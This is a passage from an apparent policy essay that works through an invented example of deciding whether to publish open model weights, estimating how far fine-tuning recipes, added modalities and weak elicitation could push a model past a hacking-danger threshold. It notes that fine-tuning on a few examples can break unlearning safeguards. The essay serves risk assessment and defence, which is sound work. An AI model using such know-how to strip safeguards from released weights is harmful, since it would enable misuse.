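Suppose a company tests a new model on a hacking exam scored from 0 to 100. The numbers here are invented. The committee sets the dangerous level *L* at 60, and after the strongest fine-tuning the company can afford, the model scores *M* = 42.

The committee expects two kinds of growth. Ordinary tinkering adds 3 points in the first year and 1 point in each later year. A new class of recipe, comparable to training on reasoning traces, adds 10 points whenever one appears. (DeepSeek's distillation added more than that to Qwen2.5-32B on both GPQA Diamond and AIME 2024, so 10 is not a pessimistic guess.)

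| New classes of recipe | Score after one year | Score after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 49 |
| 1 | 55 | 59 |
| 2 | 65 | 69 |

Over either period, the model stays below 60 if at most one new class of recipe appears and crosses it if two do. The decision therefore depends on how likely two are. If new classes arrive independently at an average rate of *λ* a year, the chance of exactly *n* in *t* years is

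*e*^(−*λt*) · (*λt*)^*n* / *n*!,

and the chance of two or more is 1 − *e*^(−*λt*) · (1 + *λt*). Nobody knows *λ* well, because the record of open models is only a few years long, so the next table tries three values.

| Average time between new classes | Chance of crossing within 1 year | Within 18 months | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2% | 4% | 26% |
| 2½ years | 6% | 12% | 59% |
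| 15 months | 19% | 34% | 91% |

If the committee accepts a 10% chance of crossing, the margin must cover at least 90% of outcomes. At the middle rate, that margin is 13 points for one year, which allows for one new class. *M* + *G* is then 55, so the company publishes the weights. For five years, the margin is 47 points, which allows for four new classes. *M* + *G* is then 89, so the company keeps the weights. The five-year decision is the same at all three rates, but the one-year decision changes if new classes come every 15 months.

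So whether the model passes depends on the period, and the committee needs a reason for the period it picks. The released weights will last longer than five years. A one-year period makes sense only if something will make the old model's ability matter less after that, most likely better open models that can do the same harm.

If the committee expects such models in 18 months, the chance of a crossing before then is 12%, slightly more than it accepts. If the company waited six months and nothing new appeared, one year would remain, with a 6% chance of a crossing. If a new recipe did appear, the company could apply it to its own weights and measure the gain before deciding. When the chance is close to the accepted limit, being able to measure part of what it would otherwise have to forecast is a good reason for the company to prefer a short delay.

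### Where the estimate goes wrong

Weak fine-tuning is the easiest mistake to make, and the calculation is very sensitive to it. Suppose a better team would have got 47 from the same weights instead of 42. One new class of recipe would then be enough to take the model to 60, and the chance of reaching 60 within the first year, at the middle rate, would be 33% instead of 6%.

A flat training curve doesn't prove that the team has reached the limit. ControlNet, for example, trained for a long time before it suddenly worked. The gpt-oss researchers list ways their own work probably fell short, including small datasets, simple agent programs and no practice on previously unknown flaws in real software. A committee can check its team by giving it an older model whose later record is public and allowing it only the methods available when that model was released. The committee can then see whether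 the team's forecast would have covered the model's later gains. For example, a ten-point margin in mathematics set for Qwen2.5-32B in September 2024 would have been too small by January 2025.

A horizon can be too short even when the growth estimate is right. Users may stay with the old model, as many did with Stable Diffusion 1.5, or the expected replacements may never arrive. A committee that picks a short horizon should write down which event it expects to end the danger, so that it can recheck that assumption before its next release.

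Outsiders can add a modality that a released model lacks. gpt-oss accepts only text, which OpenAI judged to limit its usefulness for laboratory work that depends on seeing. For one virology test, the researchers had to use only the 101 questions that didn't need pictures. OpenAI's assessment was accurate for the model it released, but the margin also has to cover a version with an image encoder attached, as in LLaVA. The developer can build and test that version itself, or at least add points to the margin for it.

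A test can also be a poor measure of the harm. Most of the biology tests were harmless substitutes that each measured a single bottleneck. A model might pass all of them without being able to guide anyone through the whole process, or fail one and still help a novice who already has the skill it tests. This is a reason to use several tests and to be wary when one of them decides the result.

### When no margin is wide enough

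In the example, no realistic improvement in testing would bring the five-year sum below 60. The company then has four main choices, which it can combine.

It can hold the model back and reconsider once better open models are available or defences have improved.

A developer can offer hosted access first. Thinking Machines proposes starting with an API for a limited group, moving to monitored public access, and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it. A hosted fine-tuning service adds a stage that allows more misuse than an API alone but less than published weights. The company has such a service, Tinker, so the proposal suits its business. A long hosted stage also lets the developer keep retesting the weights as new recipes appear. Thinking Machines says it hasn't yet worked out what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

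A developer can filter the pretraining data, which made models much harder to retrain for dangerous biology in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments. Thinking Machines suspects that filtering works when a skill depends on specific findings in particular documents, as much of biology does. Filtering is less promising for hacking because hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming.

Mild filtering may achieve nothing. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets for gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so a company can't apply it to a finished model without training it again. Safeguards added later are a poor substitute. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading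 methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge.

Finally, the company can help strengthen society's defences, which raises *L* instead of lowering *M* or *G*. Firms that make DNA to order can screen their orders, and software companies can deliver security fixes faster. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organisations using open models to watch for new variants and new methods of misuse, and to keep controls that they can update quickly, according to Help Net Security.

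If better defences raised the dangerous level in the example from 60 to 70, crossing it would take three new classes of recipe. At the middle rate, the five-year risk would fall from 59% to 32%, which is still more than three times what the committee was willing to accept. The risk would fall this much only if the defences were in place before the new recipes arrived.
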